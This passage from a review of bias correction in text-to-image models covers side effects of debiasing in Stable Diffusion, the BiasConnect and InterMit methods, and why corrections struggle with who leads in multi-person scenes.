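When Shen and colleagues corrected only race, the average share of the more common gender rose from 84% to 87%. Correcting race and gender together avoided this increase, but the share of older people fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. They had to add age as a third target to raise it again.

Shukla and colleagues studied such side effects more broadly. They corrected skew in eight attributes, one at a time, for 26 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ITI-GEN, a method that adds learned numbers to the prompt's representation. In over 29% of cases, another attribute became more skewed. Some of those changes may be small or due to chance, since the figure counts cases regardless of the size of the change.

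Their tool BiasConnect tries to predict these effects before anyone corrects the model. To see how correcting ethnicity would affect gender, it generates equal numbers of images for each ethnicity and measures whether the gender split moves closer to its target:

sensitivity = gender skew before − gender skew after

A negative score signals a problem. One model scored −0.40 for athletes because it drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern for South Asian tennis players in another test, so it probably isn't specific to one prompt.

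The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results of ITI-GEN's corrections. They can help spot likely problems, but they aren't reliable enough to replace checking the finished images. They also depend on a judge model's answers. When Shukla and colleagues changed 5% of those answers at random, the scores moved by about 10%.

Shukla and colleagues then built InterMit, a correction method that uses the scores to decide which attribute to change next. It left an average skew of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN, and often needed fewer corrections because fixing one attribute also improved another. The version they tested works by changing prompts, so careful prompting again beat a change below the prompt. The comparison doesn't show how much choosing a better order helped, because the two methods also make the corrections differently.

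### Has anyone corrected who holds power?

None of these studies shows that a change inside the model can correct relational bias. Shen and colleagues tested pictures of two and three people, and their fine-tuning made the faces more balanced. But everyone in a picture had the same job, so the test couldn't measure bias in who led and who assisted. Luo and colleagues included social relations in BiasIG, but the comparison of the three corrections doesn't include results on whether they helped models draw the requested pairings.

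Chakraborty and colleagues reviewed five earlier audits of how image generators depict people. Only Wan and Chang's audit came with a correction, FairCritic, which works through the prompt and corrects only for gender.

EAM would be hard to extend to such scenes. For a veterinarian working alone, the same layout can suit a man or a woman, so averaging the two prompts is useful. In a picture of a meeting, however, the layout includes who sits at the head of the table. Averaging "a woman directing a man" with "a man directing a woman" could produce a scene in which nobody directs, or one in which the later steps determine who sits where. If the user has asked for a woman to lead, the early steps have to follow that request rather than average the two prompts. If the user hasn't said who should lead, a fair generator would vary the leader between images, which requires a correction across many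 images rather than within a single one.
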